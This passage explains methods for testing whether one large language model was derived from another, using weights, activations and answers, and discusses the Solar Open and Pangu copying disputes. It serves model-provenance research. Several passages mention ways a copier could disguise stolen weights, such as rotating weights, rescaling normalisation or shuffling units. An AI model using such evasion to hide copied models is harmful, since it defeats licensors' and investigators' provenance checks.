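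In the still smaller Llama 3.2-1B, 13 of the 16 layers matched. Layers 12, 13 and 14 did not, although Meta says it pruned this model from Llama 3.1-8B too. Heavy pruning followed by more training can evidently hide the origin of some layers.

### Similarity fingerprints

Most other methods produce a similarity score but no p-value. HuRef, a 2024 method, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that simple reorderings and rotations cancel out. Zhu and colleagues evaded it by rotating the weights and also changing the scaling factors in the normalisation steps between layers. HuRef's three similarity scores for Llama 2-7B and a copy disguised this way were between 0.08 and 0.10, compared with between 0.03 and 0.09 for Llama 2-7B and the original Llama, which are unrelated.

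REEF, also from 2024, compares activity inside the models. The investigator runs the same texts through both and records the hidden values in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each text and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, the investigator computes a score called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score depends only on which texts each model treats as similar, regardless of which units do the work. *AttnDiff* (2026) includes a proof that reordering, rotating or rescaling the columns does not change it.

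CKA is seriously biased upward when there are few texts and many units. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that it can reach 0.976 for unrelated data with 200 texts, the number REEF uses, and 8,192 units. With so many units, the lists of values for any two texts are almost at right angles, so each text resembles only itself in both models, and the formula counts this as agreement. Related models can score lower than that. In a different set-up, *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of only 0.74 for Llama 2-7B-chat and Vicuna, both of which come from Llama 2-7B. A debiased version of the formula corrects the inflated scores.

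*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the debiased version to the weights themselves, after lining up the two models with the same kind of one-to-one matching as in the permutation test. It correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs tested. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Several methods from 2026 use singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. Reordering or rotating a matrix leaves them unchanged. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) computes them for products of attention matrices. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces each layer's gate matrix to a single number, roughly how many directions matter. This number is 4 for a matrix with four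 equal singular values, and close to 1 if one value is much larger than the rest. The method averages these numbers within each of eight sections of the model, from the first layers to the last, and compares two models by the squared correlation of their eight averages.

Across 29 pairs of models, He and colleagues got scores of at most 0.23 for unrelated models and at least 0.91 for related ones. Their example of distillation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started from Qwen weights, so its score of 0.98 against another Qwen model is evidence of inherited weights but not of copied answers. The fingerprint also has only eight numbers, and if these rise steadily with depth in two unrelated models, the squared correlation will be high.

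The functional method in *FNF* finds groups of units that tend to be active together. Liu and colleagues ran ten Wikipedia passages through each model, divided its activity into 64 such groups, and correlated each group in one model with each group in the other. The score is the highest of these 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations, so almost any two models will score above zero. Llama 2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95.

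| Method | What it compares | Changes it reportedly survives |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | Fine-tuning, simple reordering and rotation |
| REEF | Activity on the same texts | Reordering, rotation, rescaling |
| AWM (Zeng and colleagues) | Weight matrices after alignment | Supervised fine-tuning, long continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, added image or other inputs, pruning, upcycling (building a larger model from copies of a smaller one's parts) |
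| GhostSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Singular values of attention products | Fine-tuning, pruning, expansion, deliberate disguise |
| Gate spectrum (He and colleagues) | Eight numbers from the gate matrices | Fine-tuning, quantization, 50% pruning, removal of 6 of 32 layers |
| FNF (Liu and colleagues) | Groups of units active together | Fine-tuning, pruning, reordering, changes of size |

These methods don't all measure descent. Liu and colleagues count it as a success that FNF gives high scores to Qwen models of different sizes. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) makes recognising models from the same series a goal. It sorts pairs into three classes: independent origin, same series (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) and shared base. Its method compares how the overall size of each layer's weights changes from the first layer to the last. On more than 110 pairs, this separated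 the three classes better than earlier methods. Chen, Shang and Liu criticise AWM for scoring same-series pairs as low as unrelated ones.

For weight provenance, AWM's low scores are correct if the developer trained the two sizes separately. A shared recipe makes models similar even when no weights are copied. That similarity might help a buyer who wants to know which company made an anonymous model, but a licensor who treats it as proof of copying could accuse a rival that only followed the same published recipe. Thakur and Khoury try to remove this problem by first isolating the structure that independently trained models share, then comparing only what remains.

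### What a perfect score says about rare errors

Ninety unrelated pairs are too few to establish the "near-zero risk of false positives" that Zeng and colleagues attribute to AWM. AWM made no errors on those pairs, but a method with a true false-positive rate of 3.3% would do the same about one time in twenty, so the upper 95% confidence limit is 3.3%. For missed relationships, which were tested on 60 related pairs, the limit is 4.9%. Showing that the false-positive rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error.

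Even these limits assume that the pairs are independent trials and resemble the cases in which people will use the test. Both assumptions are doubtful. Researchers usually build many pairs from a few models, so one unusual model affects many pairs. For example, He and colleagues built an extended set of 120 pairs from 25 checkpoints. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, point out that most studies test models after fine-tuning, when detection is considerably easier, and that this could give "a false sense of safety".

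However, a count of errors doesn't show how far the scores were from the threshold. If unrelated pairs never score above 0.23 and related pairs never score below 0.91, the error rate on ordinary pairs is probably much lower than 3%. The greater risk is with unusual pairs, such as two models trained separately with the same recipe and data. Chen and colleagues' results are reassuring about AWM here, because it gave very low scores to the same-series pairs, which are some of the most likely to cause false positives.

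The permutation test doesn't have this problem, because its false-positive rate comes from a theorem rather than a sample of models. But anyone can evade it by shuffling the units of a copied model. It makes sense to run it first, because a tiny p-value is close to conclusive evidence of shared weights, provided the first model's file is authentic. If the p-value is unremarkable, the models may be unrelated or the copier may have evaded the test, and the alignment test or AWM can help tell which.

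### Which model is the parent

Swapping the two models leaves all these scores essentially unchanged, so the scores can't show which model came first. Dates often can, but many models have no documented history. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their parents, and they developed MoTHer, a method that tries to rebuild a whole family tree from weights alone.

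MoTHer first uses the distance between models' weights to decide which models to link. In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the number of fine-tuning steps between two models. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the rank of the difference between their weights works better. A model made with a rank-4 adapter differs from its parent by a matrix of rank 4 at most, while two models made this way from the same parent can differ by a matrix of rank 8.

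For direction, the method uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For weights w with mean μ it is

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where E means the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few weights far from the rest push it higher. Horwitz and colleagues found that it rises almost steadily while a model learns from broad data and falls while it specialises on a narrow task. In a family of specialised fine-tunes, the parent should therefore have the higher value. An algorithm then picks the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for any link that points the wrong way.

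The user has to specify which kind of training each model went through, because a difference in kurtosis that identifies one model as the parent after broad training identifies it as the child after specialisation. Versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, became more general over time, so Horwitz and colleagues reversed the rule for them. They then recovered every link except one, placing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of a sibling.

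On the researchers' own test collection, mostly image-recognition models, the method identified both the link and its direction correctly for 94% of fully fine-tuned models and for 96% to 100% of LoRA models. Accuracy fell to 79% in a tree with five generations. The researchers supplied the number of separate families in advance. Results may differ for large language models, and a copier could easily hide the link. The rotations that defeated HuRef change individual weights without affecting the model's answers, so they would probably disrupt both the distance and kurtosis measurements.

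Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, get direction from what a model has learned. Their method, TRACE, doesn't need the weights, only the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning on a task makes the training examples more probable, and a model's descendants inherit most of that gain. For each task, the investigator calculates how much more probable the examples are, on a logarithmic scale, under model m than under a possible parent f. The score for f as the parent is

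s = (largest gain) − max(second-largest gain, size of the largest loss).

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make B. From A to B, translation improves by 0.5 and mathematics stays the same, so the score for A as B's parent is 0.5. From the base model to B, translation improves by 0.5 and mathematics by 0.4, so the score for the base model as B's parent is 0.1. From B to A, translation drops by 0.5 and nothing improves, so the score for B as A's parent is −0.5. The true parent is the model from which exactly one task improves and none gets worse.

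To use TRACE, the investigator must know the base model and every fine-tuning task, and no intermediate model may be missing. Ogawa and colleagues tested it on 25 trees made from three base models. Its main version identified the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% of the time with fresh examples of the same tasks, compared with about 12% to 17% for guessing. For the trees based on Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy with fresh examples was only 23%, which was worse than assuming that every model came straight from the base. An outside investigator will rarely have a suspect's training data, so the results with fresh examples are more realistic.

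In the same experiments, distance between the weights recovered every link in all 25 trees but did not show which model in each link came from the other. If the root is known, the direction follows, because every link points away from the root. Where the weights are public, the most useful extra evidence is therefore often one reliable date or checkpoint that identifies the original model. This works only if the set includes the intermediate models. If a parent is missing, its children may look like siblings or descendants of some other model.

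A merged model has more than one parent, so a family tree that gives each model a single parent can't represent it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that can calculate each parent's share of a merge. The tool samples each model's weights at fixed positions, which requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most merging methods are close to a weighted sum, so the merged model's samples are approximately the same weighted sum of its parents' samples. For example, suppose two sampled weights are 0.2 and 0.6 in one parent and 0.4 and 0.1 in the other. A merge with shares of 75% and 25% has 0.25 and 0.475 at those positions, and the tool can solve for the shares from these values.

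The tool returns one of eight verdicts with a calibrated probability, but can decline to give one when the evidence is weak. Bin Adil and Aamir used it to infer a family graph of 55 models. The tool compares each model with a database of known base models, so it can't identify a parent that isn't in the database, such as a model its developer never released.

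## Two disputes over similar weights: Solar Open and Pangu

On 1 January 2026 the head of one South Korean start-up accused another start-up of building a state-supported model on Chinese weights. He apologised two days later. A similar accusation made in July 2025 against Huawei is still unresolved. In both cases the accusers could download the two models and compare any of their weights, so the disputes were about which statistic they chose and what they compared it with.

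### The from-scratch requirement

The South Korean project to build domestic foundation models had five teams: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Ministry of Science and ICT supplied graphics processors and required the teams to train their models from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry judged originality by technical evidence such as random starting weights and a fully traceable training run, and that reusing any pretrained weights would disqualify a model.

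Upstage entered Solar Open 100B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the model has 102.6 billion parameters, and Upstage planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 B200 processors. Solar Open sends each token to 8 of 128 experts plus one shared expert. The report acknowledges that Upstage deliberately kept this configuration close to that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and that of GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

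The requirement allowed this because it covered weights, not designs. It also didn't cover the influence of other models through training data. Upstage used machine-learning models to help generate 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and a finding that it trained from scratch doesn't identify those models.

### Cosine similarity and correlation

Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was the LayerNorm weights. A LayerNorm step rescales the list of numbers that represents a token to a standard size, then multiplies each entry by its own learned weight. Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air both have 4,096 of these weights per step. Ko compared them using cosine similarity, which for two lists a and b is

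cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Reports differ on the similarity figure. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives 96.8% "in certain sections", while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives the original figure as 0.99. When Sionic AI recalculated the similarity layer by layer, the values ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 and averaged 0.95, so either figure could be right for some of the layers, but neither is evidence of copying.

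LayerNorm weights usually start at 1.0 and stay positive during training, and any two lists of positive numbers that vary little around their averages have a high cosine similarity. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 3.98/4.02, or 0.99, even though one is high exactly where the other is low. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, is −1.

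More generally, if two lists have averages m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation r, then

cos = (m₁m₂ + r s₁s₂) / √((m₁² + s₁²)(m₂² + s₂²)).

When the averages are much larger than the standard deviations, r hardly affects the cosine similarity. If the entries of both lists typically differ from their average by 23%, the cosine similarity is 0.95 even with no correlation. Sionic AI found the same average similarity, 0.95, for Solar Open and GLM.

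Sionic AI repeated the comparison using correlation and added two reference models. Phi-3.5-MoE is an independent Microsoft model that also has 4,096 weights per LayerNorm step. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
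| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and its base | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By Ko's original measure, Microsoft's model looked at least as much like a copy of GLM as Solar Open did. The re-analysis also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for layers in the same position and 0.94 for layers in different positions. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, Solar Open's layer 10 should have resembled GLM's layer 10 much more than GLM's layer 30.

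Sionic AI checked whether INTELLECT-3's developers had frozen the LayerNorm weights, because if they had, a perfect correlation would show nothing about how well the pattern survives training. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the values in each of the first three layers, though only slightly, and the correlation was still about 1.0.

A correlation of 0.01 removes Ko's evidence but doesn't prove that Upstage trained its model independently. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune, and a derivative trained on trillions more tokens might correlate less with its base. A copier could also reorder the 4,096 entries consistently throughout the model, which would bring the correlation close to zero without changing the model's answers. Sionic AI itself concluded that LayerNorm weights can neither prove nor rule out copying, and recommended broader methods such as HuRef and REEF.

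### Upstage's records

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, replied on 2 January with a briefing. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 others watched online. Digital Today reports that he disclosed training logs and checkpoints. According to KoreaTechDesk, the loss (the model's average prediction error) started high and fell gradually, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose.

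These records are directly relevant to the ministry's question about what the weights were when training began. A similarity score compares only the finished models, so a disguised or heavily retrained copy can also score low. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so with Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, the loss should start near ln(196,608), or about 12.2. A model built on GLM's weights would probably improve much faster, even if replacing the vocabulary had made its loss start just as high.

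Checkpoints are better evidence than training logs. A dishonest developer could invent a loss curve or take one from another run, but it would be much harder to fake a series of checkpoints that starts from random weights, changes plausibly from one to the next, and ends at the published model. Outsiders can test the checkpoints with the same weight comparisons they would use on a suspected copy, if they get the files and not just a presentation about them.

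Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He correctly said that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model. Its 48 layers have two LayerNorm steps each, with 4,096 weights per step, which comes to 393,216 weights out of 102.6 billion. But he concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. Ko's comparison hadn't tested those weights, so it couldn't show that they were different.

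Kim also pointed out that Solar Open shared only about 80,000 of its 196,000 vocabulary entries, or 41%, with the other model, whereas tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70%. This is good evidence that Upstage made its own tokenizer but poor evidence about the rest of the model, because a developer can replace the tokenizer and keep most of the weights. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, gave the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B a different tokenizer, discarded its embeddings and trained it further. Their weight test found no significant match with the original after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but an overwhelming one after 3.3 billion, once the new embeddings had adapted to the inherited layers.

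Upstage was accused of manipulating a software licence. Kim said the company had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to help others run the model, and had since corrected the credit.

Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had gone ahead before further internal checks and cross-verification because the model was of national importance and he wanted to alert the public quickly.

On 15 January the ministry announced that LG AI Research, Upstage and SK Telecom had advanced to the second stage. It told reporters that it had checked the technical reports of every team except Naver Cloud and found that all of them met the design and training requirements. Experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited their references, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming and not as grounds for failing them.

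The ministry was stricter about borrowed weights and eliminated Naver Cloud for using frozen ones. Inven Global's transcript mentions encoders for audio as well as video. Naver Cloud later argued that the borrowed part was small. The ministry disregarded this argument because the evaluation had already ended, so it never ruled on whether a small enough borrowed component would be acceptable. Upstage was still taking part in the project in August 2026, according to Financial News' *Upstage unveils 'Solar Pro 4'* (2026).

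### The Pangu allegation

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, another mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper accusing the company of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had upcycled the Qwen model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and then trained it further.

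Their method uses the four attention matrices in each layer (query, key, value and output). For each matrix, the investigator computes the standard deviation of its weights. A model with 48 layers therefore gives four curves of 48 points each. The investigator rescales each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between the matching curves of two models.

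For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared this average with the scores of other pairs from a set of twelve models. Most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. They also found that the curves of several known derivatives closely followed those of their base models. One of these derivatives was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

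HonestAGI used a much better procedure than Ko did. It used correlation, so a shared average could not inflate the result, and it looked at both related and unrelated models before making its claim.

But two curves can be correlated just because they share a trend. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (1, 4, 9, 16, 25) have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise. If the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in most models, unrelated models will have correlated curves, which may be why typical pairs scored 0.3 to 0.7 and not around zero. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so 48 points carry less information than 48 independent measurements, and an ordinary p-value for the correlation would exaggerate the evidence.

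A shared recipe could have a similar effect. Chen, Shang and Liu used a related layer-by-layer curve to recognise models of the same series, including models that didn't share a base. Within the Qwen family, the highest correlations were about 0.9, not far below Pangu's 0.927. Some of those Qwen models may share weights, though, which would make their high scores less of a problem for HonestAGI's method. Zhang and Goldstein note that Alibaba's documentation leaves it unclear whether Qwen2.5-7B came from Qwen2-7B by further training.

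After the original GitHub page disappeared, sweetsky123 reposted the analysis with additions in *LLM-Fingerprint*. The repost concedes that some other models also overlap in their value and output matrices, the two where Pangu matched Qwen most closely. It also reports matches in the LayerNorm weights and in the biases (learned numbers that a layer adds to its results) of the query, key and value steps. Earlier Qwen generations use these biases, but most other open models don't. Huawei could have borrowed that design legitimately, but this alone wouldn't explain why the biases in both models follow the same pattern from layer to layer.

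The repost argues that the curves match in too many ways for coincidence. But the matches aren't independent evidence, because whatever made one set of curves similar, whether copying or a shared recipe, could have made the others similar too. The repost also mentions messages from people who claimed to be whistleblowers at Huawei, but says that nobody could verify them.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had built the model independently on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not started from another company's model. It acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source projects but said this code was properly licensed and marked, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. A lab can use open-source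 code and still train its own weights, so the admission doesn't support HonestAGI's claim. Upstage later answered its accusation with training logs and early checkpoints, but Huawei apparently did not, so its denial rests on the company's word.

HonestAGI's statistic has performed well in later testing. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known relationships. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs by mistake, it caught 99.2% of related ones. They also note that it produces a similarity score without a p-value, so users have to choose a threshold from known examples. In their comparison of 25 further models, they listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin".

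The resemblance between Pangu and Qwen is therefore unusual enough to take seriously, and is much stronger evidence than Ko had against Upstage. It doesn't justify HonestAGI's further claims that Huawei fabricated its technical report and that core contributors probably knew of misconduct, which need evidence about what people at Huawei did and knew. Early checkpoints from Huawei could show where the weights came from.

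### Choosing pairs for comparison

Interpreting a similarity score requires knowing how related and unrelated models score on the same test. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.95 between LayerNorm weights is unremarkable, but a correlation of 0.95 between the same weights would be extraordinary. The comparison pairs also need to resemble the disputed pair. For Pangu, the most useful unrelated pairs would be models of similar depth, trained separately with similar recipes. The most useful related pairs would include upcycled models further trained on trillions of tokens, since HonestAGI's paper gives Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. Qwen1.5-MoE was a sensible choice for comparison, but a single upcycled model can't show how much such scores vary.

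Ko's claim needed far less work to check. A single comparison with Phi would have exposed the problem before he published it.

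## Testing ancestry from a model's answers

Ko and HonestAGI could download the models they accused. An investigator who suspects a closed commercial service can only query it, and one who thinks a social media account is posting a model's output has only the text. Both can still test ancestry, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. The main difficulty is that unrelated models can also behave alike, especially if they were trained on similar data.

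### Counting matching answers

The tester in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. It then counts how often the suspect's next token matches each of the others'. The prompts are short and avoid obvious continuations, which almost any model would get right. For T prompts x₁ to x_T, the agreement between models f and g is

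μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the suspect model matches its possible parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 40%. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.004% of the time. With only 100 prompts, it would occur about 24% of the time.

The possible parent has to beat every control, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a fluke. The tester therefore uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, a standard correction for multiple tests. With ten controls and an overall error level of 5%, the smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.005 (0.05/10), the next at most 0.0056 (0.05/9), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If any comparison fails, the tester reports no link. If there are several possible parents, the tester picks the model with the most matches and compares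 it with all the others.

The tester's developers tried it on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real links (its recall). It was about as accurate with only 500 prompts when the developers chose ones on which the known models disagreed.

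Using more prompts isn't always better. On the benchmark of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even a difference in agreement of one percentage point is statistically significant, and similar training data could easily cause a difference that small. The 5% error level therefore limits the risk of mistaking sampling noise for a real difference in agreement, but not the risk of a false accusation.

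The choice of controls also matters a lot. With four controls picked at random, precision was 55% on the benchmark of larger, general-purpose models and below 10% on the other, more varied benchmark. If an investigator compares a medical model only with general-purpose controls, any other medical model may look like its parent.

### Independent models that agree more than relatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a case in which the output-agreement test fails. Pythia-1.4b and pythia-1.4b-deduped were trained separately on two versions of the same dataset, one with duplicates removed. Their next tokens matched 79.8% of the time. Pythia-1.4b matched one of its own fine-tunes only 77.1% of the time, and the closest of ten controls 64.5% of the time. The test would therefore have classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

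The prompts in this experiment came from the Pythia training data, which may have raised the agreement above what random prompts would give. But the problem also occurs with other models. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which used specially crafted prompts, measured more resemblance between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B, which they describe as independently trained, than between version 0.1 and any of its fine-tunes.

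Using the second Pythia model as a control would have prevented the false positive. But outsiders rarely know what data a closed commercial model was trained on, and they are even less likely to have another model trained on the same data. Such errors are probably common, because many developers use the same public web text.

### The training-order test

Kuditipudi and colleagues test a model for traces of the order of its training examples. Each new example partly overwrites what the model learned from earlier ones, so a finished model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training. A fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern.

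The owner of the original model samples passages from its training data, finds the probability that the suspect model gives to each, and checks whether later passages tend to get higher probabilities. Some passages are easier to predict than others for any model, so the owner also subtracts the score from an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is

φ = ρ(log p(xᵢ) − log p₀(xᵢ), tᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the suspect's probability for passage i, p₀(xᵢ) is the reference model's, tᵢ is the passage's position in training, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Using a reference model cut the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten.

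The p-value is exact because the owner shuffled the data. If the suspect model is independent of the training run, the shuffle had no influence on its probabilities, and the real order is no more likely to correlate with them than any other order. A standard formula turns the correlation into a p-value. The permutation test for weights uses the same reasoning, but with hidden units instead of training examples.

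The result holds whatever the training data was. A model trained on exactly the same documents in a different order should score like any other unrelated model. This deals with the main objection to output-agreement tests. Pythia-1.4b-deduped had a p-value of 0.96 when tested against the training order of pythia-1.4b, and about 10⁻²³ against its own.

The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.0008 with 100,000 passages and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

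Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases, although their detailed results contain seven exceptions. Four of the seven were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning can evidently erase the trace, but it also made three of those four models much worse than their base model at predicting ordinary text. Six models trained on neither of the Pythia orders all had p-values above 0.1, as expected.

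The trace can also survive much further training. The order in which OLMo-7B was first trained on its data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

Many APIs return text but not probabilities. In that case, the owner can ask the suspect model to continue each passage and record whether it produces the right next token. On OLMo-7B, a single attempt at each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. A real chat service may be harder to test because it may add hidden instructions to the passage or refuse to continue it.

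The test's biggest limitation is that it requires the training data in its original order. A security team or a buyer can't run it without the developer's help, and a developer that keeps its data secret can't easily convince anyone else of the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders would also need evidence that this order is genuine, because a dishonest accuser could sort its data by the probabilities the suspect model assigns to it and present the result as the training order. The accuser could rule this out by having published a hash of the real order before the suspect model existed.

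### Testing text alone

If the owner has only some text, such as an account's posts, they can run the training-order test in two ways. The one that needs less compute relies on models reusing phrases from their training data, especially data used late in training. The owner counts how many short phrases in the text also appear in each batch of training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches.

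Kuditipudi and colleagues say this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but their results suggest it takes more. On text from an unmodified Pythia checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million (roughly ten novels) and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. The method might help estimate how much of the text on a platform comes from a given model, but it can't identify the source of a few posts.

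The second version needs far less text but much more computing. The owner repeats the end of the training run several times from a late checkpoint, with the same data in a new order each time. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies. With a very small model trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text.

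Results on larger models were less consistent. Kuditipudi and colleagues used three existing checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, trained on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06. These p-values are approximate because exact ones would require many more retrained copies. In the experiments with the small model, fine-tuning the copy on just 1% as many documents as the original training run used was also enough to remove the test's power. For now, a few hundred tokens can identify which model a copy came from only if the copy is nearly unmodified.

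### Shared mistakes

Most investigators won't have ordered training data, so several groups have tried to improve the comparison of answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong, because two independent models will often agree on a correct answer but are less likely to make the same unusual mistake.

Their method, also called Stemma, starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU. It presents each question to the original model four times, rotating the answer options so that a preference for "A" or "B" doesn't affect the result. It keeps questions on which the model usually picks the same wrong option and an unrelated model usually doesn't. The 40 best questions form the fingerprint. The investigator then asks the suspect model these questions in all four arrangements and counts how many of the 160 answers match the original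 model's mistakes.

In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the original model on 32 of 40 random questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B agreed with it on 21. On 40 questions selected by Stemma, the instruction-tuned version agreed 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B agreed 10 times, the number expected from guessing.

The full benchmark had 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated pairs. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma caught 87.8% of the related pairs and the output-agreement tester caught 19.4%. Much of this difference came from the format of the prompts. Seven of the 14 original models received plain text, while most suspects received prompts wrapped in chat formatting. At the same 1% limit, the output-agreement tester caught 2% of the relatives of those seven models, compared with 33% for the other seven, which also received chat formatting.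 When every model received plain text, the output-agreement tester was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones. Stemma still caught more related pairs at the 1% limit, with 89.8% against 81.6% for the best older method. An outside investigator often can't remove a service's chat formatting, so Stemma's advantage with mixed formats is useful in practice.

The benchmark partly addresses the objection about similar training data, because three of its seven families are Qwen models with similar designs and training recipes. Those families account for 96 of the 672 unrelated pairs. A 1% limit allows six false positives, and if all six were among these 96 pairs, the false-positive rate for similar models would be about 6%. The overall rate is also uncertain, because six errors in 672 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.9%,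 and these pairs are not independent, since they reuse the same 56 models. The researchers also chose the threshold and measured the error rates on the same pairs.

Someone who knows the method could change a model's answers to MMLU-style questions. Zhang, Safronov and Martin suggest using private questions to make this harder. They also warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

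Other recent results are less encouraging. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces small typing errors into prompts and compares how the two models' answers change. This method did better than the other training-free, answer-based methods in the paper's tests, but it caught only 40% of related pairs on the LeaFBench benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate. Access to the weights can evidently make a very large difference, since HonestAGI's weight statistic caught 99.2% on the same benchmark at the same false-positive rate in Zhang and Goldstein's tests.

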